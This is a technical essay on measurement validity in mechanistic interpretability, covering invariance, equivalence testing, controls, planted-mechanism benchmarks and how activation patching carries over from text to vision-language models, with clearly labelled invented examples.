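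Scalar invariance requires equal amounts of the construct to give equal scores, including at zero. Suppose the researcher adds noise to the pictures, and replacing any part of the noisy run with clean activations improves the output a little, even if that part doesn't carry the answer. A block that doesn't carry the answer might then score 0.1 in the image model and 0 in the text model.

A claim about size needs all three levels of invariance. The first two are enough for a claim that two blocks differ by as much in one model as in the other, because a shifted zero cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. A claim about order requires only that the score rise with the construct in each domain, at whatever rate. A claim about presence doesn't need a common scale, because the researcher can compare each site with a matched control in its own domain.

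### The Mechanistic Validity thresholds

Mechanistic Validity (2026) is an online framework for judging claims that a component of a model implements some computation. It sorts existing measurements by the kind of validity they support and introduces no new ones. It lists invariance as a requirement for trusting an instrument.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance* requires researchers to test whether an instrument measures the same thing in each architecture before they claim that a mechanism generalises across architectures. That rule is sensible, but the criterion's pass condition doesn't quite match it. The instrument must give "comparable results" across model sizes and families, which invariance doesn't require. If a block really does matter less in one model, a good instrument should give that model a lower score.

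Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* page gives the example of a score that is 0.78 in GPT-2 Small and 0.31 in Pythia-160M, another small language model. The lower score could reflect a weaker mechanism or a change in what the instrument measures. Since a full invariance test is a lot of work, the page suggests instead scoring an untrained copy of each model and comparing the gains over those baselines. This can help line up the zero points, but it doesn't show that the units match.

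The criterion also gives two tests. In the first, a classifier is trained to predict from GPT-2 Small's weights which components belong to a circuit, then applied to another model. It passes if its F1 score, which combines the share of its picks that are correct with the share of true members it finds, is well above chance. Passing means that something about circuit membership carries over between the models, but this falls well short of showing that the units are equal. The second test checks whether scores differ between prompt templates, using a Welch ANOVA, which compares group means while allowing for unequal variances. It passes if the p-value is above 0.05.

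Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance* adds thresholds for the rank correlation between groups, which is 1 when both put the same things in the same order:

| Rank correlation | The framework's reading |
|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Strong invariance, so comparisons between groups are valid |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Partial invariance, so only comparisons of order are valid |
| Below 0.7 | Invariance violated |

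The claim in the top row is too strong. Halving every score in one domain, or subtracting 0.2 from each, doesn't change the rank correlation, so even a perfect correlation supports only comparisons of order.

For absolute scores, the framework uses differential item functioning analysis and treats bias in more than 20% of items as substantial. This would catch a few odd prompts, but not a bias that every item shares. A shared bias is quite likely in interpretability, since a corruption that is harsher for pictures than for sentences will probably affect every task.

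### An invented example

The scores below are invented. They are patching scores for the middle attention block on six tasks, each posed once in words and once in pictures.

| Task | Text | Images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Shape | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Size | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Position | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Comparison | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
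| **Mean** | **0.65** | **0.525** | **0.125** |

The two orders differ only in that size and position swap places. With $d$ for the difference between a task's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} = 0.943.$$

This correlation is in the top band and is unlikely to be due to chance, because only 6 of the 720 possible orders come this close to the text model's. But the band is uncertain. A second swap elsewhere in the list would lower the correlation to 0.886, and a rough 95% interval, treating $\rho$ as an ordinary correlation, runs from about 0.56 to 0.99, which spans all three bands.

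The six scores fall in largely the same order for images, but all of them are lower. The block may matter less in the image model, or the method may underestimate its importance there. We would need an anchor to tell which.

The framework's rule for prompt templates uses a Welch ANOVA, which amounts to Welch's t-test when there are two groups. For the two domains, it gives t = 1.18 and a p-value of about 0.27, which counts as a pass even though every score fell. The test compares the gap between the means with the spread of scores within each domain, and that spread is wide because some tasks score far higher than others. A paired test uses the six differences instead, which are all between 0.05 and 0.20. It gives t = 5.84 and a p-value of about 0.002.

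### Testing for equivalence

Switching to the paired test doesn't fix the rule. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a non-significant result can mean either no meaningful difference or a study too small or noisy to detect one. If p > 0.05 counts as a pass, collecting less data makes it easier to pass. The three text models and three image models above would pass the permutation test whatever their scores.

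Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test takes a meaningful difference as its null hypothesis. The researcher first sets bounds, say −0.05 and 0.05, within which a difference would be too small to matter. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the true difference is at or below the lower bound, and one of the hypothesis that it is at or above the upper bound. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 0.05 level, the researcher can conclude that the difference is small enough to ignore. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the bounds.

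For the six tasks, the paired 90% interval runs from 0.082 to 0.168. With bounds of ±0.05, the whole interval lies outside the bounds, so the domains differ by more than the researcher was willing to ignore. With ±0.10, the interval crosses the upper bound and the test can't establish equivalence. With ±0.20, the same scores count as equivalent. The researcher therefore has to choose and justify the bounds before seeing the data. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing them on the smallest difference that would still support the theory. For the claim about the attention block, that might be the gap in score between the block and its neighbours, since an error of that size could make the wrong block look important.

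Equivalence tests rightly make it harder to claim sameness from a small sample. Lakens (2017) calculates in *Equivalence Tests* that bounds of half a standard deviation need about 70 observations per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even when the true difference is zero. Few studies will have 70 text models and 70 image models. When theory gives no basis for choosing bounds, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available sample has enough power to test. For six models per domain, his approximate formula gives about 1.7 standard deviations. Two groups with barely overlapping scores could count as equivalent under bounds that wide, so it would be inaccurate to call this fallback a test of sameness with so few models.

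Equivalent scores don't prove invariance either. If the block's true importance is 0.1 lower for images but the instrument reads 0.1 too high on them, the scores will match. The test is most informative on an anchor, a case where the researcher has independent grounds to think the true difference is zero. If it is zero, any gap between the scores comes from the instrument.

### Agreement that comes from the tasks

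The correlation of 0.943 might reflect task difficulty rather than anything specific to the attention block. Suppose colour is easy for both models and comparison is hard. On a hard task, the answer may depend on many parts of the network at once, so restoring any one of them recovers little. Every block in both models would then score high on colour and low on comparison.

Psychologists check whether different methods measure the same thing with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. They measure several traits by several methods and correlate every pair of measurements. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. The lowest correlations should be between different traits measured by different methods.

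Mechanistic Validity applies this to circuits. Its example uses two tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". In the other task, the model picks a larger number. Two methods search for the circuit behind each task, one based on patching and one on the model's weights. If the patching method finds mostly the same heads for both tasks, and the two methods disagree about IOI, the "IOI circuit" may be partly a product of the method. This isn't certain, because the tasks may really share heads.

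In the invented example, the domains can serve as methods and different blocks as traits. The researcher patches another block of the image model that nobody expects to carry the answers. Suppose it scores 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25 on the same tasks. Its rank correlation with the text model's middle block is also 0.943. The correlation for the same block is then no higher than the correlation for unrelated blocks, and task difficulty is enough to explain both. If the other block had scored 0.20, 0.45, 0.25, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, the correlation would have been −0.20, and task difficulty would be a poor explanation. With only six tasks, either correlation is imprecise, so a real check would need many more tasks and several comparison blocks.

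### Testing for a shared mechanism

An instrument could pass all of this without showing whether two models work the same way. Sun and Toneva test this directly with their notion of interpretive equivalence. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they generate a sample by finding the components of a model that play no part in the task and altering them. The altered model should still solve the task in the same way.

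They then ask whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own altered version or to those of the other model. Distance here means how badly a linear map predicts one set of activations from the other, in both directions. If the models share a mechanism, the altered version should be closer only about half the time. If they don't, it should be closer nearly always. With $p$ for the share of comparisons in which the altered version is at least as close, the score, called congruity, is

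$$1 - |2p - 1|,$$

which is 1 when $p$ is one half and 0 when $p$ is 1.

Sun and Toneva calibrated congruity on networks whose mechanism they had built in. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers from each. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, although all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. On IOI, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. Some pairs, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium, had higher congruity than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

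The results are good evidence that congruity can distinguish between algorithms in transformers that receive the same input. The theory doesn't depend on the modality, but a text model and an image model have no inputs in common. A researcher would have to pair each sentence with a picture, and a poor pairing would lower congruity even if the mechanisms matched. The procedure also requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task, which for the language models came from earlier circuit studies. The test therefore still depends on how well the interpretability method works, because if patching misses part of the image model's circuit, alterations meant to be harmless will change the mechanism.

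There is also a limit on what similar activations can show. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most

$$\kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms},$$

where $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the models' activations and each $\kappa$ (kappa) measures how widely the implementations of one interpretation can vary. The error terms include the largest difference between the models' outputs. A vague interpretation such as "it combines the two numbers" fits very different networks, so its $\kappa$ is large and the bound says little, however similar the activations are.

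Transportability, which Pearl and Bareinboim introduced in 2011, is a theory for determining when a finding from one setting holds in another. The researcher draws a causal diagram and marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. The researcher can then use the theory to determine whether the original experiments and observations from the new setting are enough to derive the result there. Mechanistic Validity's *A12 — Transportability (Pearl & Bareinboim)* applies this to circuits, using the example of transferring a finding about two attention heads from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium.

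So far the framework has only a placeholder for the formal analysis. It does define an empirical check, which compares the circuits found in the two models:

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of mismatched edges}}{\text{edges in circuit 1} + \text{edges in circuit 2}}$$

If the circuits have 10 and 8 edges and share 6 of them, there are 4 + 2 = 6 mismatches, and the score is 1 − 6/18 = 0.67. That falls between the framework's thresholds of 0.8 for a transportable circuit and 0.4 for a model-specific one. The calculation assumes that someone has already matched the components of one model to those of the other, which is the configural problem again. The formal theory has a similar difficulty, because almost any component could differ between a text model and an image model. If the researcher marks them all as possibly different, little can be carried over without new experiments on the image model.

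### Several explanations for one network

These comparisons would be easier if each network had one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the usual criteria don't guarantee this. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

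The network was small enough for an exhaustive search of its circuits, which found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

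These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, though they argue that someone would have to show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. So finding one circuit in a text model and a different one in an image model doesn't show that the models differ, because two searches of the same model could also find different circuits. Finding the same algorithm in both doesn't prove that they work the same way either, since a rival algorithm might fit both just as well.

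For many purposes, it is reasonable to accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. But the claim that two models share a mechanism depends on which explanation is right. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether alternative circuits are interchangeable versions of one thing by varying seven defensible choices in circuit analysis. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

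*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) describes a more extreme version of the problem. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. They then swap a variable's value between two inputs and count how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then any network and any algorithm for a task it solves have a map that scores perfectly on this test. The proof also assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input.

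The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. In the paper's experiments, however, flexible maps reached 100% on IOI even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The kind of map allowed is therefore a setting of the method, like the choice of corruption in patching. If a linear map works for the text model and the researcher switches to a flexible one because the image model scores poorly, the image model's new score may reflect the map's flexibility, and a match between the two models' scores is no evidence that they share an algorithm.

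## First checks: repeatability, controls and networks with known mechanisms

In the invented example, the block scored 0.125 lower on average for pictures than for words. That gap means little until someone has repeated the measurement on the text model alone. If using new sentences or another reasonable setting can change the text score by 0.1, the gap may have nothing to do with pictures.

### Variation within one domain

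Most of the evidence on this comes from circuit discovery. Patching every connection, or edge, in a network is slow, so researchers often use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each patch's effect from gradients. A variant, EAP-IG, refines the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the original and corrupted inputs. With either method, researchers then average each edge's estimates over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest scores.

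Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran this procedure on three small language models. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across 100 resamplings of the same data. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72. With paraphrased prompts, the index was 0.80. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index under resampling is at least 0.8, and the average of 0.56 is below that.

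A method's settings can affect its results more than the data do. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven configurations of edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants each produced a circuit for picking a later year than the one in the prompt. One of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical one. Approximation explains some of this instability, but when Méloux and colleagues computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, an edge's effect still varied between prompts by about half its mean.

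Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a much larger effect of wording. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the prompt templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. This result may be compatible with the 0.80 for paraphrases, because Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt separately, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged over datasets and didn't paraphrase this task. An averaged circuit might look stable because it mixes the same few template-specific circuits every time.

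Some of the variation comes from how the scores are calculated. Wu and colleagues divide a circuit's error by the change in the model's behaviour between the corrupted and clean prompts, much as in the restored fraction. On one prompt, the error was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 as they added more. Such extremes usually occurred when the denominator was close to zero. A weak corruption in one domain could therefore make scores there look erratic even if the circuits were fine.

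### Expressing a gap in units of that spread

To measure the spread, a researcher reruns the analysis in each domain while varying the batch of inputs, their wording or rendering, the random seeds and any setting that a colleague might reasonably have chosen differently. With $s$ for the standard deviation of the scores across reruns, the gap in units of ordinary variation is

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{text}} - \bar{x}_{\text{image}}}{\sqrt{(s_{\text{text}}^2 + s_{\text{image}}^2)/2}}.$$

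If $s$ is 0.06 for text and 0.10 for images, the denominator is 0.082, and the gap of 0.125 is about 1.5 standard deviations. A gap of that size is noticeable, but it could easily fail to show up with a single run in each domain.

More reruns make the two averages more precise but leave $d$ roughly unchanged, so a trivial gap doesn't look important just because there are many reruns, as it can with a p-value. Reporting the gap separately for each setting also helps, since there is no reason to think that averaging over settings gives the right gap. If the gap changes sign under a defensible setting, the researcher shouldn't claim that the block matters more in either model.

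Rankings also need to be compared with their own reruns. If each domain's task ranking correlates at only 0.7 with its rerun, two domains with identical true rankings will also correlate at only about 0.7, assuming independent errors. Likewise, an overlap of 0.5 between two circuits isn't low if reruns within one domain overlap by 0.56.

### Negative controls

Repeatable scores can still be wrong. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. They found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. Similarly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe trained on a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

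The remedy is to run the whole analysis on a case that lacks the thing under test. Several controls do this, and they rule out different explanations:

| Control | What stays the same | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations and probe | The link between activation and label |
| Random direction of equal norm | Site and size of the intervention | The meaning of the direction |
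| Random components, matched in number and type | Amount of the network removed | The method's selection |
| Untrained network | Architecture and inputs | Everything learned in training |

A probe can score higher on real labels than on shuffled ones and still do no better than it would on an untrained network, because layers with random weights preserve much of the information in the input. Sparse autoencoders have also produced interpretable features from untrained transformers.

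A researcher repeats the control $B$ times and counts how often it scores at least as high as the real analysis. If that count is $k$, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. Twenty repeats are enough to get below 0.05 if none scores that high, because 1/21 is 0.048. Many controls, such as randomly rotating the activations, need no retraining.

Controls have to be run separately in each domain, as Żukowska and colleagues show with EAP. They searched two vision transformers for the circuits behind each ImageNet class, and used randomly chosen edges as a control. On one model, ViT-B, EAP's circuits were hardly more accurate than random ones of the same size. EAP runs on images and outputs a circuit, but we would learn little about how a vision model and a text model differ by comparing that circuit with one from the text model.

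### Circuits that recur for every task

Random components are a fairly easy control to beat. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) added a harder control, the circuits for other tasks. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models. They defined a task's circuit as the units that ranked in the top 10% by EAP-IG score on at least half of that task's 1,000 prompts. The units were either components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) or single neurons inside the MLP blocks.

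Consistency was measured as the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity was measured by removing the task's own circuit and comparing the loss of accuracy with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

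For most tasks, removing the component circuit did more damage than removing the same number and type of random components, so these circuits pass the usual test. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. Li and Subramani note that this may be a real feature of the models, not a fault in the method. Either way, finding MLP blocks in both a text circuit and an image circuit is poor evidence of a shared mechanism for the task.

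They also ran a second discovery method, relevance patching. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Campbell and Fiske's matrix is designed to detect this pattern, in which the choice of method affects the result more than the choice of task. The contrast between components and neurons still appeared with both methods.

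### A head that passed three tests and failed the fourth

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined a stronger kind of claim, that a particular attention head carries a particular operation. One case is clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the evidence for such a role looked good:

- **Necessary:** Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486.
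- **Decodable:** A simple classifier could tell from Qwen's selected heads which kind of problem the prompt posed, with 77–91% accuracy across the kinds tested.
- **Reversible:** Restoring the leading head's original activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

Quirke then copied that head's activation from a prompt asking for addition into one asking for subtraction. If the head carried the instruction to add, the patch should have made the answer to the addition problem more likely. It raised that answer's log-probability by 1.209. But when both prompts asked for the same operation, the patch raised the corresponding score by 1.338. So the patch was transferring something broader about the prompt than the operation. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a successful transfer of addition.

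Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and problem type. In the main results, eight heads or sets of heads repaired the damage from the prompt side, and all eight failed the transfer test.

A failed transfer could also mean that the test can't detect transfer, so Quirke tried it on states known to be portable. On prompts that left the task open, injecting a known task direction raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for something else, the same direction never worked. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, the injection overrode the prompt, but only one of three training seeds produced a state compact enough to test. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that the heads in the large models carry no portable operation. But the results show that passing the first three tests in both a text model and an image model wouldn't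 establish that two heads do the same job.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Quirke's small transformer is a positive control, a case where the effect is present and a working method should find it. A positive control for methods that find circuits must be a network whose mechanism someone chose.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. A method that searches for the circuit should find only that MLP layer and that head.

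Compiled networks differ from ordinary trained ones, though, because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own dimensions. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train networks to contain a chosen circuit. They swap an internal activation between two inputs, make the corresponding swap in the program the circuit should implement, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. They also penalise it if swapping a component outside the circuit changes the answer. InterpBench has 86 such networks, and their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained transformers.

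On 16 of them, EAP did poorly and EAP-IG did well. So the weakness that Żukowska and colleagues found in EAP on vision transformers may be partly a general one that has little to do with images.

The MIB benchmark standardises tests of how well methods locate circuits and variables. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) groups it with faithfulness evaluations, which measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's outputs when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Faithfulness scores are useful for ranking methods, but they don't supply a known true value, so they can't serve as anchors in the psychometric sense.

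### Planting one mechanism in two domains

An anchor for comparing text with images would be a pair of networks with the same planted mechanism. Tracr and InterpBench don't provide one, because their networks all read sequences of tokens. But the method could be extended:

1. Choose a program that makes sense in both domains, such as "count the red objects, count the blue ones, and report which there are more of".
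2. Generate scenes, and write each one both as a list of words and as a picture.
3. Train a text-like and an image-like network with Gupta and colleagues' penalties, so that the two counts sit at known sites in each.
4. Vary how much of the answer passes through those sites, by adding a second route that bypasses them and supplies the rest.
5. Run the instrument on both networks with the settings normally used in each domain, over several training seeds.

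The fourth step matters because a single pair of networks can't separate a shifted zero from a different unit. Suppose the researcher builds versions in which the sites carry none, half and all of the answer, and gets these invented scores:

| True share | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The text score is 0.02 plus 0.96 times the true share, and the image score is 0.12 plus 0.60 times the true share, so both the loadings and the intercepts differ. Suppose the same lines apply to the attention block in the earlier example. Its average text score of 0.65 then corresponds to a true share of (0.65 − 0.02)/0.96 = 0.66, and its average image score of 0.525 corresponds to (0.525 − 0.12)/0.60 = 0.68. In that case, the gap between the text and image scores would come almost entirely from the instrument.

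### What recovery studies find

Knowing the mechanism also allows a test of the scores that researchers use to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the one with the better faithfulness score also gave the model's answers more often on new prompts. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in ordinary pretrained language models. Among the circuits that four discovery methods returned, faithfulness preferred the worse one in this share of pairs:

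| What replaced the rest of the network | InterpBench | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average activations | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The loss was usually small when the replacement activations came from other prompts, averaging two percentage points of behaviour or less for each method, but it was sometimes much larger with zeros. Geng and colleagues think the replacements disturb the inputs to the remaining components. They restored some of the model's original signals in 100 selected wrong choices, and in 96 this reversed the preference on both the prompts used for the search and new ones. This is good evidence that the disturbance contributes to the errors, but they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and we can't tell from the successes how often a similar restoration would spoil a correct choice.

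Dhawan worked with flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The connections between its 64 cell types come from anatomists' maps and the remaining parameters come from training on a motion task, so the mechanism is unknown even though the wiring is known. To measure the true effect of each of the 604 classes of connection, Dhawan intervened on them one at a time in ten trained copies of the model.

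EAP's scores matched these effects well when calculated for the same intervention, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation fell to 0.13 when Dhawan calculated the scores for setting connections to zero but compared them with the effects of replacing connections by their average signal. Both versions still separated the 20 most important connections from the rest well. A mismatch like this between two domains could invalidate a claim about order or size without affecting a claim about presence.

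The circuits also differed between copies. In each of the 50 published trained copies of flyvis, Dhawan started with a core of 21 active cell types and added more until the motion-detecting cells recovered their tuning. They recovered it within 15 additions in 25 copies, but not in the other 25. In six of the successful copies, Dhawan also looked for a circuit in terms of connections. The circuits in these six copies needed 4 to 9 added cell types or 13 to 31 added connections, so how compact they looked depended on the unit. Repeated measurements of the same copy agreed closely, with rank correlations of at least 0.98, so rerunning the analysis on one copy would have missed most of the variation.

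### When planted mechanisms are unlike learned ones

Learned mechanisms may be messier than the ones in these anchor networks. Gupta and colleagues' networks each perform one task, so they have too few features to show superposition. Their training also discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, whereas ordinary networks often have backup routes that compensate when a researcher removes a component. Consistent with this concern, Geng and colleagues' error rates are higher in pretrained models under all three replacements, although the two groups of models also differ in their tasks and candidate circuits.

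I expect an instrument that fails on a clean planted circuit to do at least as badly on a messy one, so failure is informative. Passing is weaker evidence, and the correction in the example above is weaker still because it assumes the lines fitted to planted networks also hold for learned ones. If learned image models have more backup routes than learned text models, patching could underestimate importance more for images, and testing on the planted pair wouldn't reveal this.

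Researchers can make the planted networks more realistic by adding backup routes and training them on several tasks at once, then check whether the fitted lines change. If the lines stay the same, there is some reason to use them on learned models. If they change, researchers can still use the planted pair to show that the method is biased, but not to work out how much to correct a real model's score.

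## Carrying activation patching to a new domain

To set up a patching experiment, a researcher chooses a corruption, a site, an output metric and a control. A researcher who moves from text to images, sound or brain recordings has to make each choice again.

### Corrupting an image

Researchers often corrupt a text prompt by swapping one word for a similar one. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) introduced NOTICE, which does the same for images. It uses two photographs whose labels differ in one concept, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model answers a two-option question, and the researchers copy activations from its run on the puppy photograph into its run on the goat photograph.

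They tried this on two vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text as input and output text. In BLIP, image information reaches the text positions through separate cross-attention layers. LLaVA-1.5-7B puts image tokens and words in one sequence and uses self-attention for both. The questions covered subjects, verbs and objects (from the SVO-Probes dataset), states such as "modern" and "ancient" (from MIT-States), and facial expressions.

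With the image pairs, patching the early and middle feed-forward layers did the most to restore the right answer. With Gaussian noise on the image instead, only the last feed-forward layer stood out. Golovanevsky and colleagues report this difference in both models and conclude that noise is unreliable. They show the difference in heat maps, with BLIP in the main comparison, but do not quantify it.

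Part of their argument is that studies of text models also find the middle layers important. But this assumes that a good method will find the same layers important in a VLM as in a text model, which is the question at issue. If the last layer were actually the most important one in BLIP, the same reasoning would favour the worse corruption.

One study cited for this argument, Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall in GPT models, is also poor support for using image pairs. Meng and colleagues found a middle-layer peak by adding noise, and Zhang and Nanda found that this peak nearly disappeared when they swapped the subject instead. In BLIP, the peak appeared when the images were swapped rather than when noise was added. The two findings agree on the peak's location, but they come from different kinds of corruption.

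Their other arguments are better. Noise produces pictures unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model's activations on them may be abnormal throughout. They also made new pairs by repainting one element of a photograph with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. These gave nearly the same pattern in BLIP as the pairs from the dataset, so the result doesn't depend on one collection of photographs, though it could still depend on something both kinds of pair share.

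Image pairs also tend to differ in more ways than word swaps do. Two photographs of animals on grass differ in background, pose and lighting, and a patch carries over those differences too. Golovanevsky and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that vision transformers recognise objects regardless of background. Repainting keeps more of the scene but sometimes adds faults, such as extra fingers on a hand.

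Patching with noise doesn't always single out the last layer, either. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* also used noise on five VLMs and found that the components supporting correct answers were at middle to late depths. But it scored logits, while NOTICE scored probabilities for whole layers, and it selected components differently, so we can't tell which difference explains the disagreement. Running both corruptions on a network with a mechanism planted in a known layer would be a fairer test than checking for agreement with text models.

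Even with natural images, researchers have to choose what differs between the two runs. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, gave five VLMs images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. In their main experiment, both runs use the same image, but one question is about the colour of this strawberry and the other is about the usual colour of a strawberry. They used patching to select a small set of attention heads. Setting the output of those heads to zero flipped 68–96% of the answers based on general knowledge, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the image. They conclude that the models answer from the image by default and need these heads to answer from general knowledge.

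Contrasting two questions tends to find heads that respond to the question. When Lietzow and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the picture, the heads they selected flipped 1.8–40.6% of the answers about the picture. That is still less than 68–96%, so the asymmetry remains. But the top of the range is more than five times as high as in the main experiment, so that experiment alone would have led readers to underestimate how far the visual answers depend on particular heads. Lietzow and colleagues accept that the asymmetry may partly reflect how the models handle the two prompts, and they propose pairing each question with each picture.

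### Finding the same site

Matching patching sites by name across models can be misleading. In BLIP, patching the attention heads at the position of the correct option (the word "puppy" in the question) had a strong effect. In LLaVA, the same patch changed the logit difference by at most 0.016, averaged over examples, while patching some heads at "Assistant:", the end of the prompt, changed it by up to 0.4. A researcher who patched only the option word would have concluded that no head in LLaVA matters much. One likely reason for the difference is that information in LLaVA flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so it has to reach the end of the prompt before the model answers.

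Golovanevsky and colleagues report that BLIP's important heads link words to the matching parts of the image and that LLaVA's don't. Their main comparison patches the option word in BLIP but "Assistant:" in LLaVA, so the site changes along with the model. They also checked the option word in LLaVA and found no head that mattered consistently across tasks. Their conclusion therefore covers both of these positions in LLaVA, but not the image token positions.

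The five models in the hallucination study come from four families, and each family needed its own patching code. Qwen3-VL puts visual tokens straight into the text sequence. LLaVA and InternVL3 pass them through a learned projection first. Llama-3.2-Vision keeps them out of the sequence, and the text positions access them through cross-attention in 8 of its 40 layers.

This affects what an early layer's score means. In the models that share one sequence, noise on the visual tokens is present from the start and can spread to the text positions in the first layer. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the text positions cannot access the image before the first cross-attention layer. Up to that point the clean and corrupted runs are identical, so a patch must score exactly zero. That zero is a useful check on the code, but it is not comparable with an early layer's score in Qwen3-VL.

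Because the models have between 28 and 48 layers, the study compares them by relative depth, so that layer 14 of 28 lines up with layer 24 of 48. Components that were more active when the model hallucinated an object tended to be in early layers and at the two ends of the network, while those that supported correct answers were in middle to late layers. Fisher's exact test found no significant difference between models in this broad pattern. As with the earlier Welch test, this doesn't establish that the pattern is the same across models, especially with only 26 to 48 components per model. The layer-by-layer profiles correlated only weakly, with no correlation above 0.33 in absolute value, and the two InternVL3 models resembled each other no more than models from different families did.

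Relative depth may be a poor way to line up layers, in which case two models with the same mechanism would still show a low correlation. Researchers can instead match sites by their role in the architecture, such as the first layer where text positions can read the image, or the last position before the answer. They can identify these sites before seeing any scores. Lining up the layers with the highest scores would be circular, because it builds in the agreement that the comparison is meant to test.

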